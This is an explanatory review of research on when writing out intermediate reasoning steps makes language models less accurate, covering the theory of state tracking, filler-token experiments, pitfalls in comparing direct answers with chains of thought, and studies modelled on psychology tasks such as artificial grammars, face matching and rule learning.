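# When writing out intermediate steps makes language models less accurate

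## What does writing out state mean, and why does it usually help?

A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. For example, a model solving a word problem about a shop's stock may write the running total after each sale before giving the final number. Some papers call this reasoning a scratchpad. Models answer arithmetic problems, symbolic puzzles and most other problems with several steps more accurately when they write out these steps. Developers now also train reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. Users can switch off this thinking mode in some of these models.

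On some tasks, though, a model does worse when it writes out its working than when it gives a direct answer (one with no intermediate text before it). People also do worse on a few of these tasks when they put things into words. Both the gains and the losses occur because a model reads back what it has written and builds on it.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, networks with a fixed number of stacked layers. For each token, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, from the activations that the layer below produced for that token and the tokens before it. After the last layer, the network turns the activations at the last position into a probability for every possible next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. The software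 then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs another pass to get the next one.

The state of a task is the set of facts that matter at a given point and can change, such as which object is in which box. A model can write the current state in its own text and read it back later (written state), or keep it only in its activations (internal tracking). Mixtures of the two are common. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice between explicit, partly written and latent state as a matter of system design, and warns that a written trace may not accurately reflect the state behind it.

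### Four letters and three swaps

*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) uses a task small enough to work by hand. Four boxes hold the letters A to D, and the model must give the final arrangement after a list of swaps. Suppose the swaps are boxes 1 and 3, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 4. In Xin's format, a correct chain of thought is:

```
Start:                   1:A 2:B 3:C 4:D
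Step 1 (swap 1 and 3):   1:C 2:B 3:A 4:D
Step 2 (swap 2 and 3):   1:C 2:A 3:B 4:D
Step 3 (swap 1 and 4):   1:D 2:A 3:B 4:C
Answer:                  1:D 2:A 3:B 4:C
```

Each line depends only on the line above it and on one swap. To write step 3, the model copies the letters in boxes 2 and 3 and exchanges the other two. It no longer needs the starting arrangement or the first two swaps.

A direct answer gives only the last line, so the text contains none of the arrangements in between. To find the letter in box 2, we can trace the swaps backwards. The final swap doesn't involve box 2. The swap before it moved the contents of box 3 into box 2, and box 3 had just received A from box 1. Each look-up depends on the result of another, so the model has to work out the intermediate arrangements in its activations or find a shortcut that avoids them.

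### Why each written token adds a step

In serial computation, each step needs the result of the previous step. Within one forward pass, a layer can use only what the layers below it have computed, so serial steps use up layers. The number of layers doesn't grow with the length of the problem. A longer prompt only adds positions, which the network processes in parallel.

Writing a token adds a stage because the output from the top of the stack becomes part of the next pass's input. That pass therefore starts from a result that took the previous pass the whole stack to compute. Let *f* be the function that returns the next token for a text *x*, and let · join two pieces of text. A one-token direct answer is *f*(*x*). A model that writes its working computes *x*₁ = *x* · *f*(*x*), then *x*₂ = *x*₁ · *f*(*x*₁), and so on, so an answer after *T* written tokens can depend on *T* + 1 passes in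 sequence. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, describe the written token as a kind of recurrent state, which transformers otherwise lack.

They also worked out how much the extra steps help as the input grows. A transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can solve however long the input. If the number of written steps grows with the logarithm of the input length, the gain is slight at best. If it grows in proportion to the input length, the transformer can simulate any finite automaton, a machine that moves among a fixed set of states as it reads one symbol at a time. The four boxes are an example, with one state for each of the 24 arrangements and each swap read as a symbol. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems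 that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The proofs assume an idealised form of attention and a slightly generalised normalisation step, and the claim that the written steps add power depends on standard but unproven conjectures in complexity theory.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, reach a similar result for transformers that round every number to a fixed precision. The network's depth limits the number of serial steps it can perform without a chain, but writing *T* steps raises that limit to *T* and lets the transformer solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of size *T* can solve. They also trained small networks on composing permutations, repeated squaring and evaluating circuits. The networks with a chain needed only a few layers, while those without one needed many layers or failed.

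The standard hard case in this theory is a sequence of permutations of five objects. Four objects are easier, and a network of fixed depth with the right weights could in principle track them through any number of swaps. Yet Xin found that direct answers from models of up to 14 billion parameters fell to chance at four swaps of four letters, which depth alone cannot explain. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers from scratch to multiply out sequences drawn from a set of 60 permutations of five objects, and supplied the correct running product at every position during training. Without a chain, a network of two layers kept the product right for about 8 elements, one of four layers for about 30 and one of eight layers for about 110. The general-purpose models that failed at four swaps are far deeper, so it is more likely that ordinary training never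 taught them the procedure. He and colleagues also tested an easier set of permutations that a shallow circuit can handle perfectly. Their networks without a chain got only a quarter of the answers right, because training did not find the circuit.

The proofs concern what some transformer could compute with suitable weights. Experiments are needed to find out whether a particular trained model writes the right state and updates it correctly at the next step. He and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model that can reason at length, a verbal version of the five-object problem. With its full chain, it got 62 percent right on sequences of four rotations and 29 percent on sequences of eight.

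### Content or extra computation?

Researchers disagree about why writing out intermediate steps helps. Some think the content of the text helps, because it records facts, operations and intermediate values that the model can condition on. Others think the tokens help mainly because each one gives the model more computation before it produces an answer, regardless of their content.

To tell these apart, an experimenter can replace the working with filler tokens, such as dots or a counting sequence, which give the model the additional positions but nothing to read. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a 34-million-parameter transformer to decide whether a list contains three entries that sum to zero. It reached 100 percent accuracy with dots and failed without them. But it learned to use the dots only after training on worked solutions whose steps could all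 run in parallel, not on solutions whose later steps depended on earlier results. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, commercial models of the time, gained nothing from filler on common benchmarks.

Some newer models do benefit from filler without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) put filler between the question and the answer for two large open-weight models. On small systems of equations, accuracy rose from 31 to 61 percent for DeepSeek V3 and from 18 to 36 percent for Kimi K2, and the researchers could read the intermediate values from the activations at the filler positions. A Qwen model of comparable scale improved only slightly on a letter-finding task and not at all on addition.

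So extra tokens can help even when they have no content. But dots are the same whatever the model has computed, so they can't carry a result from the last layer back to the first. They allow more parallel computation but add no sequential steps. On the five-object problem, He and colleagues let Qwen models finish their reasoning, then replaced it with filler of equal length. No model scored above 3 percent at any sequence length, about the same as a model with no chain.

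Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, varied the length of real reasoning. They sampled 25 models many times on the same problems and paired a shorter chain with a longer one from the same model, keeping only pairs that followed the same plan. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, the longer chains lowered accuracy by half a percentage point for independently trained reasoning models and raised it by about two points for a family of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Labellers who could not see which chain had succeeded then sorted the extra text by function. Restating and elaborating never distinguished the successful chains, but checking a result did for the DeepSeek family and, to a lesser extent, for the other reasoning models. In a separate experiment, they padded concise chains with fluent text that contained no reasoning, and accuracy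 stayed close to that of the concise chains.

These results favour the content account, but not conclusively. Wang and Reid acknowledge that their experiment cannot measure what the first stretch of working contributes through computation alone, because they compared chains with longer chains. The two accounts also partly overlap on serial tasks. The second pass contributes more than the first because it takes the first pass's output as input, so the extra depth depends on the content of that output, including any wrong tokens.

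### The ordinary benefit

Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, measured the benefit on tasks that require little besides tracking state. In LinearWorld, three people stand in a row and swap places. In HandSwap, three people exchange what they hold, which is an apple, a banana or nothing. In Lights, switches turn the lamps in three rooms on and off. The researchers asked models for the state after every number of updates from zero to ten, on 50 episodes per task, with and without an instruction to reason in writing. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3 70B, for which the instruction made the clearest difference.

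| Task | Instruction | 1 update | 5 updates | 9 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinearWorld (two options) | none | 82% | 66% | 56% |
| | reason in writing | 86% | 90% | 72% |
| HandSwap (three options) | none | 100% | 32% | 36% |
| | reason in writing | 100% | 82% | 60% |
| Lights (two options) | none | 96% | 88% | 58% |
| | reason in writing | 100% | 98% | 100% |

With 50 episodes, a score near one half has a standard error of about seven points, so single cells deserve little weight, but the pattern across them is clear. Almost every model answered nearly perfectly when there were no updates, which rules out a failure to understand the question. Without written steps, Llama 3 70B's accuracy fell towards chance on the two swapping tasks.

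Weaker models gained less from written reasoning. Llama 3 8B scored 36 percent on HandSwap after ten updates without it and 34 percent with it. Written reasoning raised GPT-3.5's score by 22 points after a single swap but did not raise it after ten. Writing out the state helps a model that can carry out each update correctly, which these models often could not do.

### Which comparison shows that writing does harm?

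To show that writing out steps is what lowers accuracy, an experiment has to compare the same model's accuracy on the same problems when it writes out steps and when it answers directly. Discussions of this question often include experiments with two other designs.

One type of comparison is between long and short reasoning. Both conditions include written steps, so lower accuracy with longer reasoning shows at most that the model wrote too much, and often it doesn't show even that. In Wang and Reid's raw samples from Qwen3-4B, longer chains tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.25), but this relationship nearly disappeared when they compared chains that followed the same plan. Models tend to write more on attempts that are already going badly, so length looks like the cause of the failure even when it isn't.

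The other compares an intact trace with one that contains an error. Xin, for example, replaces one arrangement in the box task with a different, legal but wrong one and lets the model continue. This measures how much the answer depends on the text. A model can depend completely on its text and still be much more accurate than if it hadn't written it, so a large drop in accuracy after an inserted error is not evidence that writing out steps hurts.

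Even a comparison with a direct answer can mislead, most simply when the two conditions use different models. If a reasoning model scores lower than an ordinary chat model, the cause may be its training rather than the steps it writes out. It is better to use the same weights for both conditions, as Xin did. But to get a direct answer from a reasoning model, the experimenter has to suppress its thinking. Brauer and colleagues did this in their filler tests on the reasoning model Kimi K2.5 by starting its reply with an empty thinking block. A model that has learned to reason at length may be at a disadvantage when it cannot, and the comparison would then overstate the benefit of writing out steps.

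A model may also write out its reasoning in the direct condition, where it isn't told to. GPT-4o scored close to 100 percent on all three of Rezaee and colleagues' tasks, with or without the instruction to reason. Its replies grew longer as the number of updates rose in both conditions, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.91, which suggests that it was writing out its reasoning even without the instruction. Its scores are therefore almost no evidence of how well it tracks state internally.

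A model that writes out steps always runs more forward passes than one that answers directly, so a gain in accuracy could come from the extra computation rather than the content of the steps. A comparison with filler text of equal length helps separate the two. A loss is less ambiguous, because too little computation can't explain why a model does worse with more passes. Cai and colleagues list evaluation at matched budgets among the field's open problems.

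An experimenter who caps a model's output and marks unfinished answers as wrong can conclude that writing out steps lowered accuracy when only the cap did. When He and colleagues stopped Qwen models partway through the five-object problem and forced an answer, the chain began to help only once it could run to 512 tokens. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, Qwen3-32B got 13 percent right with the first quarter of its chain and 60 percent with the first three quarters. Accuracy rose roughly in line with how often the part they kept already contained the answer.

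Formatting problems can make either method, writing out steps or answering directly, look less accurate than it is. In Xin's pilot runs, with five boxes and no labels on the positions, small models got almost no steps right. Xin therefore labelled the boxes and had the model restate each swap, so that the task would measure tracking instead of layout. Some direct answers in the final experiment also look suspect. Llama 3.2 3B was right on 0.2 percent of problems with four or more swaps, while guessing among the 24 legal arrangements would be right about 4 percent of the time. A score that far below chance suggests malformed answers more than bad tracking.

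## Does written reasoning fail on tasks where deliberation impairs people?

Psychologists have found several tasks on which people do worse when they put their thinking into words. Describing a stranger's face can make it harder to pick that face out of a set of photographs later. Trying to state the rule behind a set of letter strings can make it harder to tell which new strings follow it. In both cases people have information they cannot easily express, and their words capture it poorly.

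In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested whether a chain of thought lowers language models' accuracy on tasks where verbal thinking impairs people. They chose six kinds of task, expanded one psychological experiment of each kind into at least a hundred problems, and ran models on them with and without written reasoning. The reasoning made models much less accurate on three tasks: judging whether strings fit an artificial grammar, recognising faces, and learning labels that break a rule. Results were mixed on the other three, which involved contradictions, tilted glasses and a choice of apartment.

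### Artificial grammars

An artificial grammar is a small made-up system of rules for letter strings. It can be drawn as a map with a start, an end and four points in between, connected by one-way arrows that each carry a letter. A string is valid if it spells out a route from start to end. After studying some examples, people can tell valid new strings from invalid ones, but they usually can't explain how. In a 1993 experiment by Fallshore and Schooler, people who had to verbalise did worse than people who did not. However, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that only some studies find harm from telling people to look for rules.

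The model version used 100 randomly generated grammars. In each problem, the model saw 15 valid strings from one grammar and judged whether a new string followed the same rules. Each grammar had 44 new strings, half of them valid and half with one wrong letter, for a total of 4,400 problems. Guessing would score 50 percent.

| Model | Direct answer | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% |
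| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 60.5% | 58.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.7% | 57.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 51.5% |

With written reasoning, all eight models scored between 52 and 68 percent. Their scores varied much more when they answered directly, so the size of the loss depends mostly on how well a model did without written reasoning. GPT-4o had the highest direct score. Three of the Llama models, whose direct scores were not far above chance, lost only about two points.

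Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 1.8 points. Liu and colleagues treat this as no real change and report a p-value of 0.97, but a value that high suggests they tested only for a loss. If so, the evidence for Sonnet's gain is about as strong as the evidence for the small losses in the Llama 3 models, which they count as significant.

In one case, GPT-4o's written reasoning led it to reject a valid string, DGBDQC. The examples it had been given included FDMQUQC, FDXDC and DGBDC. GPT-4o wrote that all the examples had seven letters, although FDXDC has five. It then listed the letters it thought were possible at each position, noted that DGBDQC had only six letters, and answered no. Checking pairs of neighbouring letters would have been much simpler and given the right answer. Every pair in DGBDQC (DG, GB, BD, DQ and QC) also occurs somewhere in the 15 examples, whereas a wrong letter will often create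 a pair that doesn't.

Comparing neighbouring letters with a list of examples takes few steps that depend on earlier ones, so a chain of thought adds little, and a false rule in the chain can lead the model to a wrong answer. Liu and colleagues did not examine activations, so this explanation of why direct answers do well is an inference from the task and the transcripts.

On a subset of 440 problems, GPT-4o scored 94.0 percent when it answered directly and 62.5 percent with ordinary written reasoning. Telling it to use a suitable method, looking for pairs of neighbouring letters, raised the written score only to 68.4 percent. Tree-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes several lines of reasoning and then votes for the best, reached 64.6 percent. On the full set, the gap between direct answers and written reasoning stayed at 23 to 25 percentage points with more random sampling. It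 was 12 points for simpler grammars with five nodes, 17 for those with four, and zero for those with three, where both methods were always right.

The paper's most prominent number, a loss of 36.3 points, comes from the same 440 problems but compares two different models. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 57.7 percent. The researchers could not switch off its reasoning, so they compared its score with the 94.0 percent that GPT-4o scored when answering directly. GPT-4o itself lost 31.5 points on these problems when it wrote out its reasoning, so most of the gap remains when the same model is compared with itself. But the 440 problems cover only ten grammars, on which direct answers did unusually well, so the 23-point loss on the full set is the better estimate for GPT-4o.

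All the models in these experiments date from 2024. In *Implicit In-Context Learning*, Ma and Xu (2025) ran a related test on GPT-4o and the newer o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. The models judged 120 strings from a grammar and learned after each one whether they had been right. Both improved with practice, and GPT-4o was more accurate overall, though the evidence for the difference was moderate (a Bayes factor of 4.6). In a second experiment, the models read 24 valid sentences in an invented language and then judged new ones. GPT-4o accepted about 60 percent of the valid test sentences. o3-mini rejected nearly all of them, and in many runs it explained afterwards that a sentence had to match one of the examples.

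In a third experiment, Ma and Xu taught the models plural endings for nine invented nouns and then asked for the plurals of new nouns. In one condition, most of the nine nouns took the same ending. GPT-4o gave new nouns this regular ending 42 percent of the time in that condition, compared with 76 percent for o3-mini and 65 percent for adults in the original human study. The reasoning model, o3-mini, was therefore closer to the adults, so reasoning models don't do worse at every kind of pattern learning. These experiments can't isolate the effect of written reasoning, because the models were trained differently and o3-mini ran at a low reasoning setting.

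### Faces with the same description

In 1990, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a staged bank robbery. Some participants then spent five minutes writing a description of the robber, while others did an unrelated task. Later, 38 percent of those who wrote a description picked the robber from eight photographs, compared with 64 percent of the others. Psychologists call this effect verbal overshadowing. The usual explanation is that words poorly capture the fine differences between faces, and that the description interferes with a better visual memory.

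Liu and colleagues turned this into a matching task for models that accept images. The model is shown a face and must find the same person among five candidates. The task has 500 problems, with faces made by an image generator. All the people in each problem share the same race, gender, age group, eye colour, and hair length, colour and type, so describing only these features doesn't help the model choose.

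All six models scored lower with written reasoning. GPT-4o fell from 64.0 to 51.2 percent, Claude 3 Opus from 44.0 to 29.6, Gemini 1.5 Pro from 66.0 to 54.6, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 97.8 to 94.8. The other two models, both versions of the open-weight InternVL2, scored below the 20 percent expected from guessing, with or without written reasoning, because they often answered that all the pictures showed the same person. Their results therefore reveal little about recognition, and the larger version's two-point drop was not statistically significant.

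In the transcript that Liu and colleagues print, GPT-4o lists hairstyle and visible clothing as features to compare, finds a matching ear shape and hairstyle in one candidate, and picks the wrong person. These features are easy to name, but they were poor evidence of identity because the image generator had copied the pose and style of the correct picture into the wrong candidates.

A follow-up experiment does not fit this account well. The researchers gave GPT-4o 100 problems in which the candidates' descriptions differed, so that hair or age could rule some of them out. If the loss came from descriptions that can't separate the faces, it should have shrunk. Instead it grew from 13 points to 29, with accuracy at 61 percent without written reasoning and 32 percent with it. Liu and colleagues rightly take this as a sign that the effect generalises, but it also suggests that something other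 than the shared description lowers accuracy. They tested one such possible cause, that writing makes the model lose track of which picture is which, by using pairs of pictures and a yes-or-no question. Accuracy still fell, from 72 to 62 percent, though with 100 problems a gap of that size could partly be noise.

The human effect has been tested much more thoroughly. Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues (2014), in their *Registered replication report*, repeated the robbery experiment in 31 laboratories, all of which registered their plans beforehand. By mistake, the shared protocol put the description straight after the video and a 20-minute crossword between the description and the line-up. In that order, describing the robber lowered the rate of correct identifications by 4 percentage points. Then 22 of the laboratories reran the experiment in the order used in the first of the 1990 experiments,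 with the crossword first and the description just before the line-up. This time, describing the robber lowered the rate by 16 points, a substantial effect but smaller than the original one of about 25 points.

Describing the robber may have lowered the rate of correct identifications by making participants more cautious, rather than by impairing their recognition. These studies couldn't separate the two explanations because every line-up contained the robber, and participants could answer that he was absent. Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes, in *The Effects of Verbal Descriptions on Performance in Lineups and Showups*, added line-ups without him to do so. Participants who described the robber immediately could tell him from innocent people about as well as the control group could, but those who described him 20 minutes later did worse. The later descriptions also had a lower ratio of distinctive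 to generic facial features, which may explain why timing matters.

Verbal overshadowing is real in people, but it does not closely match what happens in the models. A person describes a face from memory, and the harm appears once that memory is 20 minutes old. A model still has the picture in its context while it writes and answers, so it does not rely on a fading memory. It also had to choose one of the five candidates, so caution cannot explain its lower accuracy. More likely, its answer follows the written comparison even where the image contains better evidence. Poor descriptions may do harm in both cases, but in different ways.

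### A rule with exceptions

Explaining helps people discover broad patterns, but it can impair learning when those patterns have exceptions. In a 2013 study by Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder, participants learned to sort vehicles into two classes. One feature predicted the class most of the time, and another was unique to each vehicle. Participants who had to explain the classifications kept looking for a general rule, learned more slowly and made more errors.

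Liu and colleagues built 240 lists of ten vehicles. One kind of feature, such as whether a vehicle drove on glaciers or in jungles, matched the class for eight of the ten vehicles. Transmission, seat covers and number of doors were irrelevant, and each vehicle had a different licence plate. The model labelled the vehicles one at a time and received the correct answer after each guess. All earlier vehicles, guesses and corrections stayed in its context. It repeated the list in a new order each time until it labelled all ten correctly or had made 15 passes.

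After the first pass, a model can solve this task by looking up the plate. Answering directly, GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes to finish the list, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2.3 and Claude 3 Opus 2.4. With written reasoning, the averages rose to 12.5, 6.4 and 5.5. GPT-4o often didn't finish within the limit of 15 passes, so its average understates how many it needed. GPT-4o was more accurate with written reasoning than when answering directly on the first pass, when there was nothing to look up and a sensible guess helped. Its accuracy with written reasoning then levelled off at eight out of ten, which is the share of vehicles that follow the rule.

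The transcripts suggest why. In one, GPT-4o takes "Class A" to mean heavy commercial vehicles and considers whether a vehicle that drives in jungles sounds like one. It discusses the automatic transmission, the cloth seats and the number of doors, but never mentions the plate. The plate is an arbitrary code, so it doesn't help explain what the classes are, whereas driving on glaciers or in jungles seems to.

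The chain probably doesn't fail because the correct answer is hard to put into words. In another variant, the researchers replaced the plate with a plate type, 0 or 1, that matched the class perfectly, so the correct rule fitted in half a sentence. When answering directly, GPT-4o reached a perfect pass after 1.8 passes on average. With written reasoning, it still reasoned about the wrong feature, and in 29 of 30 trials it failed to reach a perfect pass within seven passes.

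Better instructions removed the problem. When the researchers told GPT-4o to focus on the plate, written reasoning succeeded within 15 passes in 11 of 30 trials. When they told it to check first whether an earlier vehicle had the same plate, written reasoning succeeded in 14 of 15. With both instructions, written reasoning and direct answering each got every list right on the second pass. These instructions worked much better than the fix for grammars. Writing therefore does not in itself stop a model from learning exceptions. GPT-4o follows a bad strategy by default when it reasons in writing, and a user has to know the right strategy to correct it.

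### Contradictions, glasses and apartments

The three remaining tasks show that human failure often does not predict model failure. The table gives accuracy with direct answers and then with written reasoning. For contradictions, it shows results on the largest of three problem sets, and for apartments, on the hardest of three levels.

| Model | Contradictions | Tilted glasses | Apartments |
|---|---|---|---|
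| GPT-4o | 53% → 94% | 38% → 40% | 47% → 45% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65% → 68% | 42% → 38% | 50% → 62% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 63% → 59% | 42% → 38% | 35% → 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73% → 68% | 35% → 36% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56% → 82% | not tested | 42% → 6% |

The first task asks whether two statements can both be true. One has the form "if A, then always B", and the other is either "A, but not B", which contradicts it, or "not B", which doesn't. People who first explain how a contradictory pair could both hold become worse at noticing the contradiction. Models that wrote out their reasoning often did much better, even when prompted for the same kind of explanation. Liu and colleagues point out that the human participants had no training in logic, while models' training data contains a great deal of it. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, which gained most, had been close to guessing without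 written reasoning. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, two of the better models at answering directly, lost four to eight points on the two larger sets when they reasoned in writing.

In the second task, two glasses differ in shape, and only one contains water. The model has to choose how full the empty glass should be for the water in both to reach the rim at the same angle. People do better when they imagine tilting the glasses than when they reason in words. Liu and colleagues found no significant difference in any model's accuracy with and without written reasoning. They suggest that models lack the bodily experience that helps people imagine the tilt, so written reasoning doesn't replace a better method. But with only 100 problems per model, a loss of five or even ten points would probably not have been statistically significant.

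The third task is to choose the best of four apartments. In a 2004 experiment by Dijksterhuis, people read 48 statements about four apartments, with a few seconds for each statement. Those who then worked on a distracting task chose better than those who deliberated. The explanation is that conscious thought can't hold so many facts, whereas an overall impression can reflect them. Models don't face this limit, because the statements stay in their context. Liu and colleagues gave them 80 statements per apartment, along with how much the tenant cared about each, which turns the problem into a long sum. Writing out steps helps with that kind of work, and with it Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved by 10 to 14 points at all three levels of difficulty.

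Llama 3.1 70B's drop from 42 to 6 percent on this task isn't evidence of worse judgement, because the model often gave no answer after deliberating. The version for models also differs from the human experiment in the feature that is supposed to cause the human failure. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a model with a limited memory of the statements might show a loss. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether deliberation would harm a model that had to rely on an overall impression.

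### How well do human failures predict model failures?

Liu and colleagues tested whether written reasoning did worse on their six tasks than in earlier comparisons chosen at random. The six tasks had produced 50 comparisons of direct and written answers, counting each model and each variant in the main results. The team drew 100,000 random samples of 50, with repeats allowed within a sample, from 378 earlier comparisons that Sprague and colleagues had assembled from common benchmarks. No sample had an average loss in accuracy from written reasoning as large as that on the six tasks, and only 11 had at least as many comparisons in which written reasoning did worse.

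This is good evidence that using the psychology literature to choose tasks finds accuracy losses more often than choosing at random from standard benchmarks. But random choice is a weak comparison, because many standard benchmarks contain mathematics or logic, on which written steps usually help. A researcher who knew no psychology might also have done better than random by avoiding tasks with several dependent steps.

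The calculation also treats the 50 comparisons as independent evidence, although they come from six tasks and a small group of models. They include the comparison between o1-preview and GPT-4o, and three losses that came from Llama 3.1 70B not answering. The losses are concentrated in the tasks on grammars, faces and exceptions. By a count of the published results, 17 of the 18 comparisons on those tasks are losses, compared with 13 of the 32 on the other tasks.

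To predict that written reasoning will make a model less accurate on a task, one needs to know why people do worse when they think aloud and whether the same cause applies to the model. Liu and colleagues include this check in their method. They argue that models should share failures that come from the limits of language or from a habit of generalising, but not those that come from a short memory or a lack of training in logic. The argument is reasonable, and the results fit it. But they present these reasons partly as expectations and partly as explanations for the results, so it is unclear how much of the division between shared and unshared failures they would have predicted. A stricter test would fix the predictions before trying new tasks.

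### Word associations in newer models

*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) came closer to such a test. It started from the implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words when two categories share a key. Someone who sorts faster when "flower" shares a key with "pleasant" than with "unpleasant" presumably associates flowers with pleasant things. Many people show stereotyped associations on this test even though they reject the stereotypes when asked. One theory is that people acquire these associations through statistical learning, by picking up which words and ideas tend to occur together.

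If that theory is right, and written reasoning disrupts statistical learning as it seems to with artificial grammars, then reasoning should weaken these associations in models. Apsel and Jones checked this with a text version of the task. The model reads a shuffled list of words about careers and families, for example, and labels each with a man's or a woman's name. A score of 1 means every label follows the stereotype, 0 means no tendency either way, and −1 means every label goes against it. They tested 15 stereotypes, 50 times each, on models from four companies.

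Turning on thinking mode lowered Claude Opus 4.1's average score from 0.59 to 0.18. The reasoning model o3 similarly scored lower than GPT-4.1 (0.13 versus 0.41), though these are different models. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about the same with thinking mode on or off (0.52 and 0.49), and prompting Llama 3.3 70B to reason step by step left its score at 0.46.

A second experiment used words without social content. "Cause" and "restore" are neutral, but people mostly write about causing bad things and restoring good ones. The models rated such words as neutral when asked directly, yet tended to pair "restore" with pleasant words and "cause" with unpleasant ones. Reasoning did not significantly change this tendency in any of the four model families. If reasoning generally suppressed associations that come from word statistics, these associations should have weakened along with the stereotypes.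 Apsel and Jones suggest instead that developers train models to avoid social bias, and that reasoning gives this training more influence over the answer in some models.

The result limits the human analogy but does not contradict the findings on grammars. A model learns the associations of "cause" from its training data but has to work out an artificial grammar from 15 strings in the prompt. Written reasoning could interfere with learning from the prompt without affecting associations learned in training. The bias scores also have no correct answer to compare with, so a lower score shows that reasoning changed the response but not that it made the response less accurate.

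## Which text tasks do models answer better directly?

Researchers have compared chain-of-thought reasoning with direct answers on ordinary text benchmarks as well as in psychological experiments. The usual baseline is *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague et al., 2024), which concluded that a chain of thought helps mainly with mathematics and symbolic reasoning. On other tasks the average effect should therefore be small, and some comparisons will show a loss by chance. A loss needs explaining if it is large or recurs across many models. The best example of a recurring loss is on problems where a model must work out a rule from examples.

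### Learning a rule from examples

In pattern-based in-context learning, the prompt contains several input-output pairs that follow one unstated rule, and the model has to give the output for a new input. In one problem, the list 81, 18, 0, 41, 0, 89 becomes 41, 0, 89, and the list 20, 89, 0, 53, 73 becomes 53, 73. The rule is to keep everything after the first zero. Artificial grammar tasks are similar, but the model only judges whether a string is valid.

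Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, took 8,594 such problems from nine datasets and gave them to 16 models, none of them reasoning models. One prompt asked for the answer alone, without explanation. Another asked for the reasoning first and then the answer. The examples were identical in both conditions and contained no reasoning. The table gives the average accuracy across models. (The two Gemma 2 models sat out ARC, whose problems were too long for them.)

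| Dataset | What the model produces | Direct answer | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | a transformed grid | 10.0% | 7.5% |
| MiniARC | a smaller transformed grid | 17.1% | 10.4% |
| 1D-ARC | a transformed single row | 41.3% | 34.9% |
| RAVEN | the missing symbol in a row | 17.3% | 7.4% |
| List Function | a transformed list of numbers | 44.6% | 38.8% |
| SCAN | a sequence of actions from a command | 62.8% | 60.0% |
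| MiniSCAN | a translation between invented languages | 20.9% | 17.2% |
| SALT | a translation from English into an invented language | 37.7% | 34.2% |
| COGS | a translation from English into a formal notation | 19.7% | 14.9% |

Written reasoning lowered the average score on every dataset, by 5.1 percentage points overall. Because the scores are low, direct answers had a relative advantage of 20 percent. Written reasoning scored lower than direct answers in 126 of the 142 pairings of a model with a dataset. More elaborate prompts did even worse, with ReAct, which has the model alternate between thoughts and actions, scoring 8.0 points below direct answers and tree-of-thought prompting 9.6 points below.

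Larger models generally scored higher, and Zheng and colleagues note that they were occasionally as accurate with written reasoning as when answering directly. But the loss in percentage points did not shrink with size. Averaged over the nine datasets, DeepSeek-V3, the largest open model they tested, lost 6.8 points, while Llama 3.1 8B lost 4.9. A few of the steepest drops, such as Gemma 2 27B's fall from 16.6 to 1.1 percent on RAVEN, could reflect answers in an unusable format as well as poor reasoning.

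Zheng and colleagues then tested several explanations. One was that a chain of thought puts text between the examples and the answer, which may make the examples harder to use. They had six models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down to one before answering. This irrelevant text added roughly 150 to 1,200 tokens, compared with 150 to 500 for a typical chain. Accuracy generally fell as the text got longer, although filler text helped some models solve small systems of equations.

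Two results suggest that the content of the reasoning, and not just distance, lowers accuracy. On MiniARC and COGS, models did better after reciting irrelevant text than after reasoning, even when the irrelevant text was longer. The researchers also removed any final answer from each model's own reasoning, placed that reasoning before the examples and asked for a direct answer. Accuracy rose substantially but remained below that of direct answers with no reasoning in the prompt.

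To find out what is wrong with the content, Zheng and colleagues asked models either to state the rule behind a set of examples or to apply a correct rule given in the prompt. On List Function and MiniSCAN, models were worse at finding rules than at applying them. On MiniSCAN, they succeeded at both for only 5.3 percent of problems, but their ordinary chains of thought reached the right answer on 16.7 percent, so many right answers must have followed wrong rules.

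In one problem with the rule about the first zero, Llama 3.1 405B had to apply the rule to a new list, 18, 91, 89, 21, 0, 53, 40, 93. The model wrote that the rule keeps numbers smaller than the number before them, with a special case for zeros. It then wrote a matching Python function, which returns 89, 21, 53, 40. Its final answer was 53, 40, 93, which is correct but does not follow from anything it had written.

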